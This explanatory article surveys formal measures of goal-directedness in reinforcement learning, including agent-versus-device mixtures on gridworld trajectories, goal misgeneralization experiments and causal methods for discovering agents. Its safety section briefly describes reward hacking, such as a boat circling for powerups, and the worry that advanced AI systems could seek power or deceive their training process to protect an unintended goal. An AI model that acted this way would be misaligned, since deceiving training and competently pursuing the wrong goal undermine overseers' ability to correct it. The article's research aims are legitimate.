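# Applying formal goal-directedness measures to trained reinforcement learning policies

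## What it means to score a policy for goal-directedness

A goal-directedness measure assigns a number to how well the pursuit of some goal explains a system's behaviour. Researchers have computed such numbers mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. This learning produces a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The measures apply either to policies or to records of what a system did. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) computes the probability that a system is an agent with a goal rather than a device that maps inputs to outputs. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better than chance one can predict a policy by assuming that it optimises some stated function. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera,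 2024) trains classifiers to recognise policies that are near-optimal for randomly drawn rewards. The output of any of these can be called a "goal-directedness score", but the scales differ, and a system's score on one measure is of little use for predicting its score on another.

### Policies, rewards and utilities in a small world

A simulated mouse lives in a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5. It starts in square 3, and there is a piece of cheese in square 5. At each step the mouse tries to move one square left or right, and if it hits an end wall, it stays where it is. It receives a reward of 1 for every step that ends on the cheese square and 0 for every other step. The cheese never runs out.

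A world like this one, built from squares, is called a gridworld. It is also a Markov decision process (MDP), which *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) defines as a tuple (S, A, T, I, R, γ). S is the set of states, here the five squares, and A is the set of actions, left and right. T gives the probability of each next state for each present state and action, I gives the probability of each starting state, and R is the reward function. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so how the mouse got to square 4 doesn't affect what happens there.

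A policy π running in this world produces a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the value of a policy is its expected return. With γ = 0.9, a policy that always moves right earns nothing on its first step and then 0.9 + 0.81 + …, for a total of 9. No policy does better, so this one is optimal. A policy that flips a fair coin at every step has a value of about 1.8.

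Skalse and colleagues also define what remains of an MDP when R is removed from the tuple. Anyone measuring goal-directedness needs that object because they don't want to presuppose the goal. They keep the rest of the corridor MDP fixed and try different functions in place of R. "Reward" is what the environment gives, and "utility" is what a researcher hypothesises that the policy maximises. The two are the same kind of mathematical object, but the cheese reward is a fact about the corridor, while "the mouse is after square 5" is a conjecture about the mouse that can be false even if training rewarded nothing except cheese.

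### The learner, the policy and the recording

Skalse and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a process, such as stochastic gradient descent, that yields a sequence of candidate policies and tends to move towards those with higher reward. One could reasonably call this search goal-directed because it is designed to raise the return, but that doesn't make the resulting policy goal-directed. Learning algorithms often settle on suboptimal policies, and the search eventually stops. Once engineers freeze the result, the trained policy is a mapping from states to action probabilities that no longer changes in response to reward.

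A recorded trajectory contains less information than a policy. If the mouse moves right three times, it may be following the policy that always moves right, but the coin-flipping policy would also produce this trajectory one time in eight. The recording also doesn't show what the mouse would do in squares 1 and 2. MacDermott and colleagues define their score for a policy, but note that averaging over a set of full trajectories gives an unbiased and consistent estimate of it, so the distinction between policies and trajectories matters less with many recordings. Orseau and colleagues score trajectories one at a time, and the experimenter can choose the moves in their gridworld, so a trajectory need not come from a policy.

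It also matters where a policy came from. In a world as small as the corridor, dynamic programming can compute the best policy exactly, without any learning. It calculates how much each square is worth if the mouse acts as well as possible from there on, then selects the best action in each square. Telling such a policy from a random one is a fairly easy test for a measure, because trained policies mostly fall somewhere in between, and there is no reason to expect their mistakes to look like random noise.

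### From the intentional stance to a measurement

The idea behind these measures comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers how an opponent might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. The opponent could trace the machine's physics, which Dennett called the physical stance, or follow its program and assume it works as designed, which he called the design stance. He thought the best chess computers of the day were already too complex for even their designers to predict in either way. The opponent does better to work out the most rational move, given the rules and aims of chess, and expect the computer to make it. This is the intentional stance, and most people take it without noticing. If a mouse sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, they expect it to go to the cheese, without knowing how it was raised or what its neurons are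 doing.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes the intentional stance, a strategy that predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out the beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and assuming that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. He also claims that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and voluminously is a believer in the fullest sense. The strategy can be used for measurement without accepting that claim, because its success comes in degrees. A typical chess position has very many legal moves, of which Dennett guessed that perhaps half a dozen have anything to be said for them, so the intentional stance can rule out most moves even when it fails to identify the one played. If the moves are assigned probabilities, this narrowing can be measured by how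 much probability the hypothesis "it is pursuing this goal" gave to what the system actually did. MacDermott and colleagues take this step. On their reading, one may ascribe a utility function to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

How much it helps to describe a system as pursuing a goal depends on what that description is compared with. Orseau and colleagues compare it with a mechanical rule. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path unexplained, while Newtonian physics gives the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, merely reacts to the position on the board, but a mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge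 list of arbitrary-looking weights, while "it wants to win at go" is short. MacDermott and colleagues compare with random choice instead, and the two baselines can give different results. The behavior of the mouse that always moves right is as far from random as possible, but "move right" is also a complete mechanical description of it, so the mouse could score very high against random choice but not against a mechanical rule.

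Different researchers could choose different baselines and lists of candidate goals when scoring a policy, but once these are fixed, how well the goals predict the policy's behavior is a matter of fact. Dennett made a similar distinction about the intentional stance, and it seems the right way to think about these scores too. Xu and Rivera describe the stance as roughly the view that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, but by 1981 Dennett was resisting something close to that reading. He allowed that anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but held that the facts about its success or failure "are perfectly objective".

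### Which goal, and how much of one

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an older line of work, also infers goals from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, the reverse of finding a policy for a given reward. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes IRL algorithms as inferring a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations.

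IRL researchers generally assume that the demonstrator, or "expert", has a goal, and they try to find out what it is. An IRL algorithm given recordings of the mouse that always moves right may well return a reward for square 5. It will also return a reward function for the coin-flipper, perhaps a nearly flat one, because it always returns a reward function. Orseau and colleagues point out that inferring an agent's intentions leaves open whether the system should have been classed as an agent in the first place. MacDermott and colleagues draw a similar distinction between IRL, which infers which goal a system is optimising, and their own question of how far the system can be seen as optimising a goal at all. IRL would attribute the same goal to a mouse that heads for the cheese on eight steps out of ten as to one that never errs, but the first mouse should have a lower goal-directedness score.

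The two problems use mostly the same methods. All three measures above fit or sample reward functions in some form, so they share the main difficulty of IRL.

### The trivial-fit problem

Dennett illustrated the difficulty in 1981 with the example of a lectern. Using the intentional stance, we can treat the lectern in a lecture room as a fully rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We can then correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett objected that this prediction adds nothing, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

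Such tailoring provably works for any policy π in any MDP whose reward function is left unspecified and whose discount factor γ is less than 1.

If the mouse receives the same reward c at every step, every trajectory has the return c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). All policies therefore have the same value, so every policy, including π, is optimal.

Now suppose that π is deterministic, so that in each state s it always takes one action, π(s). Define a reward on its own actions: R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise. Following π from any state collects 1 at every step, for a return of 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can collect more than 1 per step. A policy that takes a different action in some state with probability p gives up at least p when it starts from that state. So π is the only policy that is optimal from every state. (If one counts only the return from square 3, another policy can tie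 with π by differing in squares that neither ever reaches.)

According to *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the constant reward is the standard example in papers concerned with whether IRL is well posed. Ng and Russell had already named degeneracy, the large set of reward functions for which the observed policy is optimal, as a key issue. Skalse and colleagues credit Leike and colleagues (2018) with the general result that any desired behaviour is optimal under some reward function, and give a similar construction for policies that depend only on the current state.

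A constant reward does little harm to a prediction-based measure of goal-directedness. It makes every action equally good, so predictions based on it are no better than chance. A reward for taking whatever actions the policy takes is a more serious problem. It predicts a deterministic policy perfectly, but only because it was copied from the policy's behaviour. A measure that allowed such rewards would give every deterministic policy the top score, even one whose action in each state was chosen by coin toss.

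Any usable measure therefore needs a rule that excludes such fits. MacDermott and colleagues let the researcher restrict the utility function to variables other than the actions, such as the states. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. Orseau and colleagues take this approach in their general theory, though their experiments use a list of four goals. Xu and Rivera compare how likely a policy is to arise from one way of drawing rewards with how likely it is to arise from another way of generating policies.

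Restricting the variables in the utility function is only a limited safeguard. In the corridor, the square the mouse left and the square it entered determine which way it moved, so a utility function over pairs of successive squares brings the problem back. Even a utility function over single squares can make many policies optimal. For example, a mouse that moves back and forth between squares 3 and 4 forever is optimal for a utility function that assigns 1 to those two squares and 0 elsewhere. The mathematics doesn't determine whether this counts as a goal or is an artefact of the formalism.

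Dennett thought that equally warranted but radically different interpretations of the same system were a real worry in theory but a negligible one in practice, at least for human beings, because people have so many connections to the world that hardly any alternative interpretation fits them all. A bare thermostat has so few that if it is wired to a water tank or a train, the same states come to be "about" water levels or speed. Most goal-directedness measurements have been made on small gridworld policies, which are surely closer to the thermostat than to a person.

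### Why safety researchers want a score

Suppose the cheese is in square 5 throughout training and someone then moves it to square 1. The trained policy, which always moves right, now goes straight to the wrong end of the corridor, stays there and earns 0. The coin-flipper still earns about 1.8, by symmetry. Judged by return, the coin-flipper is the better policy, but the returns don't show that it wandered while the trained policy went efficiently to the wrong place.

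In this second kind of failure, called goal misgeneralization, a trained policy stays competent under conditions unlike those of training but pursues an unintended goal. It differs from reward hacking, which Skalse and colleagues define as optimising an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. Their examples include a boat that circled to collect "powerups" instead of following the race track, because its designers had rewarded the wrong thing. In the corridor, the designers rewarded what they intended, but the policy learned to pursue something that merely coincided with it.

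A policy that competently pursues the wrong goal can usually do more damage than one that behaves incoherently, because it can work around obstacles and carry out what it starts. Xu and Rivera worry that advanced AI systems might seek power in pursuit of such a goal, or deceive their training process to protect it from change. They want to measure coherent, goal-directed behaviour because they regard it as a prerequisite for this scenario. MacDermott and colleagues expect a measure to help with evaluating dangerous capabilities and with governance. They also cite calls from Yoshua Bengio and Dennett to design systems that are explicitly not agents, and a developer who tried this would need a way to check the result. A measure could also help someone build more goal-directed systems on purpose, but MacDermott and colleagues judge the added risk small, since a bad actor can already train a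 system directly on a harmful goal.

It is an open question how much a score could reveal before the conditions change. In the training corridor, "reach the cheese" and "reach the right-hand end" predict exactly the same moves, so no score computed from behaviour there can favour one over the other. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes behaviour only in the conditions under which it is run. They suggest that intervening on the environment might separate true goals, which still predict behaviour when conditions shift, from spurious ones that correlated with them, but they leave this to future work. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a LessWrong essay, similarly proposes requiring that an intentional model of a system hold up in situations not yet observed. It acknowledges that building such a model takes further assumptions about how the system works inside, which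 behaviour alone does not supply.

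## Agents against devices on gridworld trajectories

Orseau and colleagues tested their comparison of agents with devices in a small simulated maze. A yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right unless a wall is in the way, and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) have fixed positions. An observer records the triangle's moves and asks whether they would have been better predicted by assuming that the triangle is heading for one of the balloons or that it reacts mechanically to whatever is in front of it.

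The observer doesn't know in advance which mechanical rule or which balloon to test, so Orseau and colleagues average over all of them. The device mixture is a weighted average of the predictions of all the mechanical rules, and the agent mixture does the same for all the goal-seekers. Each mixture gives a probability for the whole sequence of moves. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the moves came from an agent rather than a device.

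### The device mixture

A device's move in this maze depends only on the kind of square directly ahead (wall, empty or one of the four balloons) and on its last move, which also determines which direction counts as ahead. Six kinds of square and four last moves make 24 contexts. A deterministic device is a table that assigns one move to each context. For example, one table could make the device keep going until there is a wall ahead, then turn. There are 4²⁴ possible tables, roughly 280 trillion.

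The observer doesn't have to go through them one at a time. Orseau and colleagues let devices behave partly at random, so that each context has its own probabilities for the four moves, and they treat all such sets of probabilities as equally likely beforehand. Averaging over them gives a formula that needs only counts:

M_d = product over contexts c of [ 3! × n_up! × n_down! × n_left! × n_right! / (n_c + 3)! ]

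Here n_c is the number of times the triangle was in context c, and the other four numbers count the moves it made there. Statisticians call this a multinomial estimator. If the triangle has been in a context n times and made a certain move m times, the formula gives that move a probability of (m + 1)/(n + 4) on the next visit. The first move in a new context always gets 1/4. If the triangle keeps making that move there, the probabilities rise to 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on. Behaviour is therefore easy to predict when the triangle returns to a few contexts and repeats its earlier move in each.

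### The agent mixture

Predicting a goal-seeker's moves requires knowing which moves are good. Orseau and colleagues therefore turn the maze into four MDPs, one per balloon, with a reward of 1 for reaching that balloon and 0 everywhere else. Solving an MDP gives the best move, or several equally good ones, from every square. The agents in the mixture are derived from these solutions, without any learning.

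An agent that never erred would give probability zero to any trajectory with a single wrong step, so the agents in the mixture err on a fraction ε of their steps. An ordinary ε-greedy policy picks at random among all four moves on those steps and may hit on the best one by luck. Orseau and colleagues use a variant that picks only among the moves that are not best. With ε = 0.2 and one best move, their agent makes that move with probability 0.8, where the ordinary version would make it with probability 0.85. Their reason for the change is that it lets them average over all values of ε between 0 and 1 in closed form, so the observer needn't guess how careless the triangle is. For a utility function u and a trajectory of T steps, the result is

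π_u = [ product over best steps of 1/b ] × [ product over other steps of 1/(4 − b) ] × 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, T⁺)

where b is the number of equally good best moves at that step, T⁺ is the number of steps on which the triangle made one of them, and C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T. The last two factors are what remains of ε. With all values of ε equally likely, every count of good steps from 0 to T is equally likely too, and so is every arrangement of a given count. The agent mixture is the plain average over the four goals:

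M_g = ¼ × (π_red + π_green + π_blue + π_magenta)

Suppose the triangle takes 20 steps towards the magenta balloon, making the only best move at each step. Then π_magenta is 1/21 and the mixture gives the trajectory a probability of at least 1/84. Random guessing would give it 1/4²⁰, about one in a trillion. A single wrong step would bring π_magenta down to 1/21 × 1/20 × 1/3 = 1/1260, still far above chance.

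Because ε ranges up to 1, the mixture also includes "agents" that never make a best move. A triangle that consistently avoided the magenta balloon would therefore be fairly predictable under the magenta goal and would get some credit as an agent. This may be appropriate, since avoiding something is also a goal.

### From likelihoods to a posterior

Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures equal prior weight, one half each. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

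P(agent | trajectory) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

The probability of any long sequence of moves is tiny, so the paper reports negative log likelihoods, −ln M_d and −ln M_g, where lower means a better prediction. Assigning equal probability to each of four moves gives ln 4, or about 1.39, per step, which is a baseline for the numbers below.

When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, the negative log likelihood is 18.16 for the device mixture and 11.31 for the agent mixture, so M_d = e^(−18.16) ≈ 1.30 × 10⁻⁸ and M_g = e^(−11.31) ≈ 1.22 × 10⁻⁵. The posterior probability of a device is M_d / (M_d + M_g), or about 0.001. The odds depend only on the difference between the logarithms, which is 6.85, and are about e^6.85 ≈ 940 to 1 for an agent.

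The table gives the figures for all six trajectories, with the odds that follow from them.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | device, 290 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent, 940 to 1 |
| Detour to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent, 98,000 to 1 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | device, 110 billion to 1 |
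| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, 12 to 1 |
| Changing goals, switching allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent, 700 trillion to 1 |
| Changing goals, switching not allowed | 64.49 | 92.14 | device, 1 trillion to 1 |

The prior weight of the mixtures hardly matters with odds this large. An observer who started with a 1% probability of an agent would still favour the agent explanation by more than 9 to 1 after seeing the straight run.

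### Reading the numbers

The circling triangle made 25 moves, for which guessing uniformly among the four directions gives a negative log-likelihood of 34.7 nats. The agent mixture did worse than guessing, because moving in circles doesn't fit the goal of reaching any balloon. The device mixture did much better. A triangle that cycled through right, down, left and up in open space would visit four contexts six or seven times each, and the formula gives 18.1 nats for this trajectory, almost exactly the reported figure.

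Wall-following was a less obvious case. Orseau and colleagues admit that one is tempted to describe this triangle as wanting to avoid walls, but they think the appearance of agency goes away once one has the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". (Their table lists 17.24 as the agent's negative log posterior here. The likelihoods imply 25.46, and the verdict is the same with either number.)

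On the detour to the blue balloon, the triangle took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, so somewhere between 15 and 30 of its steps failed to bring it closer. The posterior probability of an agent is still 0.99999. The agent mixture gave the triangle's moves an average probability of 0.34 (geometric mean), compared with 0.28 for the device mixture and 0.25 for random guessing. None of these is a good prediction, but the odds are lopsided because a small advantage multiplies over 66 steps. A recording twice as long and equally inefficient would roughly square the odds. The posterior therefore measures how confident an observer should be that some goal on the list predicts the moves better than the mechanical rules do, and it can be near 1 even for a system that pursues its goal poorly. The likelihoods per step are a better score for the degree of goal-directedness.

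Random moves raise a related problem. Blind guessing over 100 steps has a negative log-likelihood of 138.6, which is lower, and so better, than either mixture achieved. The posterior probability of a device is still 0.92, because the two probabilities must add up to 1 and the device mixture fit slightly better than the agent mixture. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that random behaviour is hard to explain as either an agent or a device. If "it moves at random" were added as a third hypothesis with an equal prior, it would receive about 95% of the posterior. A verdict of "device" can therefore mean either that a simple rule predicts the behaviour or that neither hypothesis predicts it well, and the likelihoods are needed to tell which.

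### Goals that change

In the remaining trajectory, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. (The paper calls the first balloon magenta in one sentence and blue in later ones.) Much of this trajectory is a mistake if the goal is any single balloon. The agent mixture scores 92.14 and the device mixture scores 64.49.

People often change their goals midway, and Orseau and colleagues wanted such behaviour to count as an agent's. They borrowed a technique from data compression called a switching prior, which averages over all possible sequences of goals instead of single goals. At step t the agent keeps its current goal with probability t/(t + 1) and draws a new one with probability 1/(t + 1), so changes become less likely over time. The technique didn't combine well with the closed-form average over ε, so they used 50 evenly spaced values of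 ε instead. The calculation then takes about 50 times longer, which is manageable with four goals and a few dozen steps.

With the switching prior, the agent mixture scores 30.30. It also gives the probability of each goal as the triangle moves. For a while, the moves rule out only one balloon and are consistent with any of the others. After the change of direction, the mixture identifies the green balloon with certainty only once the triangle has entered the middle corridor.

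For the same moves, the switching prior changes the odds from a trillion to one for a device to 700 trillion to one for an agent, which shows how much the result depends on what an observer is prepared to call an agent. Orseau and colleagues used this prior on this trajectory alone, but even if they chose it after seeing the data, that matters little here. If a system never changes its goal, the prior adds at most ln(t + 1) to the negative log likelihood, about 4.2 after 66 steps, which is too little to reverse the result for the detour. They also report that it made little difference on the other trajectories.

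### What is on the lists

The same dependence affects the wall-follower. All four goals in the agent mixture are balloons, so no agent in it has any reason to stay by a wall. Even if one added a goal with a reward of 1 for every step that ends beside a wall, the rule about turning would probably still score better. Along a straight wall, going forward, going back and bumping into the wall all keep the triangle beside it, so three of the four moves tie for best and each gets a probability of at most 1/3. Over 30 steps, this gives a negative log-probability of at least 33 nats.

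A goal tailored to the route would predict the moves far better. If the utility function rewards each step clockwise along the walls, a single move is best at every step. For a triangle that always makes that move, the mixture's log loss is at most ln 5 for the choice among five goals plus ln(T + 1) for the average over ε. For 100 steps, that is 6.2, compared with 20.09 for the device mixture. The wall-follower would then be classified as an agent at odds of about a million to one, even though its moves are the same. This is the trivial-fit problem again, and choosing four goals by hand avoids it only if the observer already knows what goals the system might have.

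The list of devices matters just as much. In the maze, a device's contexts don't include its position. If they included its row and column, the device could have a table with the right move for every square, and after enough trips to the magenta balloon the device mixture would predict those moves very well. Trained policies are often of this kind, since a neural network that receives the triangle's position and outputs a move is a mechanical rule with access to the whole map. The experiments compare short-sighted reaction with planning on a known map, which is a sensible comparison but narrower than the words "device" and "agent" suggest. Orseau and colleagues call their posterior subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

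The agents are a narrow class too. They know the map perfectly, and their errors are equally likely at every step and spread evenly over the inferior moves. An average chess player is plainly trying to win but makes systematic errors, such as repeatedly missing the same kind of threat. The general theory of Orseau and colleagues allows for an agent whose model of its environment is wrong or still improving, but they didn't put such agents in the maze. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) deals with goals and beliefs together, but only in theory, and considers it likely that inferring an agent's whole mental state from its policy would be computationally infeasible.

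### Priors over everything

For the general case, Orseau and colleagues propose replacing hand-made lists with every rule that a computer could follow, weighted by Ray Solomonoff's prior. Each device is a program, and a program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs get more weight. If some program of 100 bits describes the system correctly, the mixture's total loss exceeds that program's loss by at most 100 bits, however long the trajectory is. They suggest the same prior for reward functions, so that a goal made up to fit one particular trajectory would get a low weight because it takes many bits to write down.

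Nobody can run this calculation exactly because Solomonoff's prior is incomputable. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) note in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* that this has limited the prior's application.

It would also be a poor way to tell agents from devices. The set of all programs includes a planner that takes a goal and works out the best moves, so any agent can also be described as a device, with a description longer only by the length of the planner. The agent mixture's advantage can therefore never exceed this fixed amount, but the device mixture's advantage has no such limit. If a system pursues a goal but errs in some regular way, a program that includes the errors will predict it better at every step than an agent with random errors, and given enough data the test will classify the system as a device.

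To weaken this effect, Orseau and colleagues turn to speed priors, which give less weight to programs that take a long time to run. In the version that Filan and colleagues introduce, a program of length ℓ that needs t steps to produce the observed sequence has a weight of 2^(−ℓ)/t. Planning takes many steps, so a device program that plans loses most of its weight. But the agent mixture isn't penalised for the time its planning takes, so if every device is penalised for computation, everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising the goals as well, for example by doubling the exponent so that a goal of length ℓ has a weight of 2^(−2ℓ). They don't derive the factor of 2, and a different factor would move the line between agents and devices.

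Speed priors are computable but hardly practical. Filan and colleagues show that Jürgen Schmidhuber's original version takes exponential time to compute, that their own takes doubly exponential time, and that neither can be computed in polynomial time in general. The maze experiments don't use either of these priors or Solomonoff's. All the numbers above come from the 24 contexts and the four balloons.

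### Scripted moves and trained policies

The numbers also come from trajectories the experimenters chose, one for each kind of behaviour they had in mind. The verdicts agree with what most people would say about these examples, which is a reasonable first check. But Orseau and colleagues didn't score a trained policy, so these results don't show how the method would classify one.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on video-game mazes in which a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the networks still went to the corner. The paper bases its definition of goal misgeneralization on the agent and device mixtures. To check the definition, the researchers had Orseau compute both mixtures in a 20 × 20 gridworld. This time the possible goals were every accessible square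 and the current position of the intended goal, and there was no switching prior.

The experiment compared four kinds of trajectory. The first took the shortest path to a goal in its usual place, and scored 20.8 for the device mixture and 5.7 for the agent mixture. The second took the shortest path to the usual place although the goal had moved, and scored 30 and 14.1. The third found the goal wherever it was, and scored 30.5 and 10.5. For all three, the probability of an agent was at least 0.9999. The fourth, meant to resemble a policy that has memorised a single path, moved at random for 50 steps unless it happened to cross that path. It scored 69 and 72, which made the probability of an agent 0.067.

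The longer list of goals lets the method detect competent pursuit of the wrong goal. If "reach the goal, wherever it is now" had been the only candidate, a trajectory that ran efficiently to the old location would have looked like a string of errors. Including up to 400 squares as candidates lowers the log likelihood only slightly, by at most about 6 units, compared with 1.4 for the four balloons. The failed trajectory is less informative. Random guessing over 50 steps gives a log loss of 69.3, so the device mixture did no better than chance, and the verdict means that none of the hypotheses predicted the moves.

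Langosco and colleagues computed these numbers on scripted trajectories, although they had trained policies available. The script for the misgeneralizing case imitates what their networks did in the maze, but without the mistakes. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. They also describe a more faithful agent mixture, which would require training a policy for each candidate reward and seeing how often it produced the observed trajectory, but they call this intractable in practice. Xu and Rivera point out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds, and they approximate the comparison with a trained classifier.

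One could train a policy in a maze the size of the one with the balloons and score it on an ordinary computer, because once the four MDPs are solved, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals and steps. But the trained policy might find the magenta balloon from most squares and get stuck in one corner, where it pushes against the wall until the recording ends. A hundred such steps would add about 12 to the device mixture's log loss, because the triangle repeats one move in one context. They would add more than 100 to the agent mixture's log loss if there was a single best move that the policy kept missing. The posterior would then favour a device, more strongly the longer the recording ran, even if the same policy went straight to the balloon from everywhere else.

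## Finding agents by intervening on their environment

The agent and device mixtures use only what a system did, so a system that behaves optimally by accident may be mistaken for an agent. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as a plumber's plug would, but if the pipe were wider, the plumber would make a bigger plug and the rock would stay the same. They also note that describing behaviour by a goal saves nothing when there is very little behaviour to describe. If a mouse chooses once between left and right, recording the choice takes one bit, and no description of a goal is shorter.

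Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They test for this by changing the world and checking whether the system's policy changes too.

### Causal graphs and mechanism variables

The paper's main example is a world of three squares in a row, with a mouse in the middle one. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy. Its position afterwards (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is in the right square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The mouse gets a utility (U) of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

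A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly influences the second. Here the graph is D → X → U, because the choice D affects the outcome U only through the mouse's position X. An intervention forces a variable to take some value. Causal modellers write do(X = right) for picking up the mouse and putting it in the right square. Seeing the mouse in the right square is evidence that it chose to go right, unless someone put it there.

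A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that marks some variables as decisions and others as utilities. It leaves the rule for each decision open, and an agent chooses the rule that maximises its expected utility. Kenton and colleagues call the version with any number of agents a game graph. Safety researchers use such diagrams to work out which parts of the world an agent has an incentive to influence. They usually judge for themselves which variables are decisions, and a mistake can lead them to a wrong conclusion about safety. Kenton and colleagues want to identify the decisions by experiment instead.

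To do this, they give each ordinary (object-level) variable a mechanism variable, which represents how the object-level variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of X, written X̃, is the slipperiness p of the ice. Intervening on X̃ changes p, while intervening on X just moves the mouse once. The mechanism of U is Ũ, the probability q that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism of D is D̃, the mouse's decision rule.

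Causal modellers commonly assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. This is reasonable for ice and cheese, but a mouse that learns the ice has changed may choose differently, which gives an arrow from X̃ to D̃. Kenton and colleagues therefore allow arrows between mechanisms and identify agents by looking for these arrows.

The mouse can respond only to changes it knows about. Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining that someone places the mouse in the same world over and over, and that it learns only from earlier trials. The mouse can adapt to a change in the ice because that change applies to every trial. If someone moves the mouse in a single trial after it has finished learning, its rule stays the same. To find out what D̃ is, an experimenter has to watch many trials after the learning has settled, and strictly, infinitely many.

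### From interventions to decisions and utilities

The first algorithm begins by finding all the arrows. For each ordered pair of variables W and V, the experimenter fixes every other variable, sets W to one value and then to another, and compares the resulting distributions of V. If they differ for at least one choice of values, there is an arrow from W to V. The mouse's world has six variables, including the mechanisms, so there are 30 ordered pairs to test.

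The algorithm then picks out some of the arrows between mechanisms as "terminal". An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is terminal if it passes two checks:

1. Ṽ still responds to W̃ after the experimenter has cut W off from everything it influences. This shows that W matters for its own sake and not only as a means to something else.
2. Ṽ stops responding to W̃ after the experimenter has cut V off from everything it influences. This shows that V was adapting because of its effects.

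The experimenter makes these cuts by changing mechanisms, so that an agent can learn about them.

The second algorithm turns the terminal arrows into labels. If there is a terminal arrow from W̃ to Ṽ, then V is a decision and W is a utility. All remaining variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect, directly or through one another, belong to the same agent. (A third algorithm works in the opposite direction and derives the arrows between mechanisms from a game graph.)

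In the mouse's world, choosing right leads to the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left leads to it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter changes q from 0.9 to 0.1, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that knows about the change will choose left, so there is an arrow from Ũ to D̃. If the experimenter instead leaves q at 0.9 and changes p from 0.75 to 0.25, left is again the better choice, which gives an arrow from X̃ to D̃.

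Only some interventions would reveal these arrows. The advantage of right over left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so changing q from 0.9 to 0.6 does not change the best choice, and if p is 0.5, no change in q affects it. The algorithm therefore tries all settings of the other variables before it rules out an arrow.

The arrow from Ũ to D̃ passes the first check because U has no effects to cut. For the second check, the experimenter sets the mouse's position by coin flip, regardless of its choice. The mouse then has no reason to care where the cheese is, so the arrow is terminal. The arrow from X̃ to D̃ fails the first check, because if the mouse gets the cheese at random wherever it stands, it has no reason to respond to the ice. D is therefore a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance variable, as expected.

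### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms give the correct game graph under five assumptions:

1. Decisions and utilities that form a connected group belong to a single agent, and each such group contains at least one of each.
2. Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent plays optimally in every situation.
3. If several rules are equally good, an agent chooses between them by a fixed order of preference, so it never switches without a reason.
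4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows pointing into them.
5. The experimenter can set each mechanism to any deterministic function.

They consider the first assumption the most restrictive and show what happens without it. For example, if a human and a robot share a utility, the algorithm attributes all their decisions to one agent. For trained policies, the second assumption is surely the hardest to meet, since reinforcement learning often settles on suboptimal policies. The fourth rules out any variable that adapts like a decision but isn't one. The theorem therefore shows that the algorithms recover the labels when the system consists of ideal agents and ordinary mechanisms, but not what they would find in other systems.

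A weaker guarantee is that the algorithm will identify a decision if the model includes something the agent cares about enough, and if the experimenter can make changes that alter the agent's best policy and that the agent can respond to. However, it may also label other variables as decisions. In the abstract of the 2023 journal version, reprinted in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, Kenton and colleagues add that the algorithm works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

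### An actor and a critic

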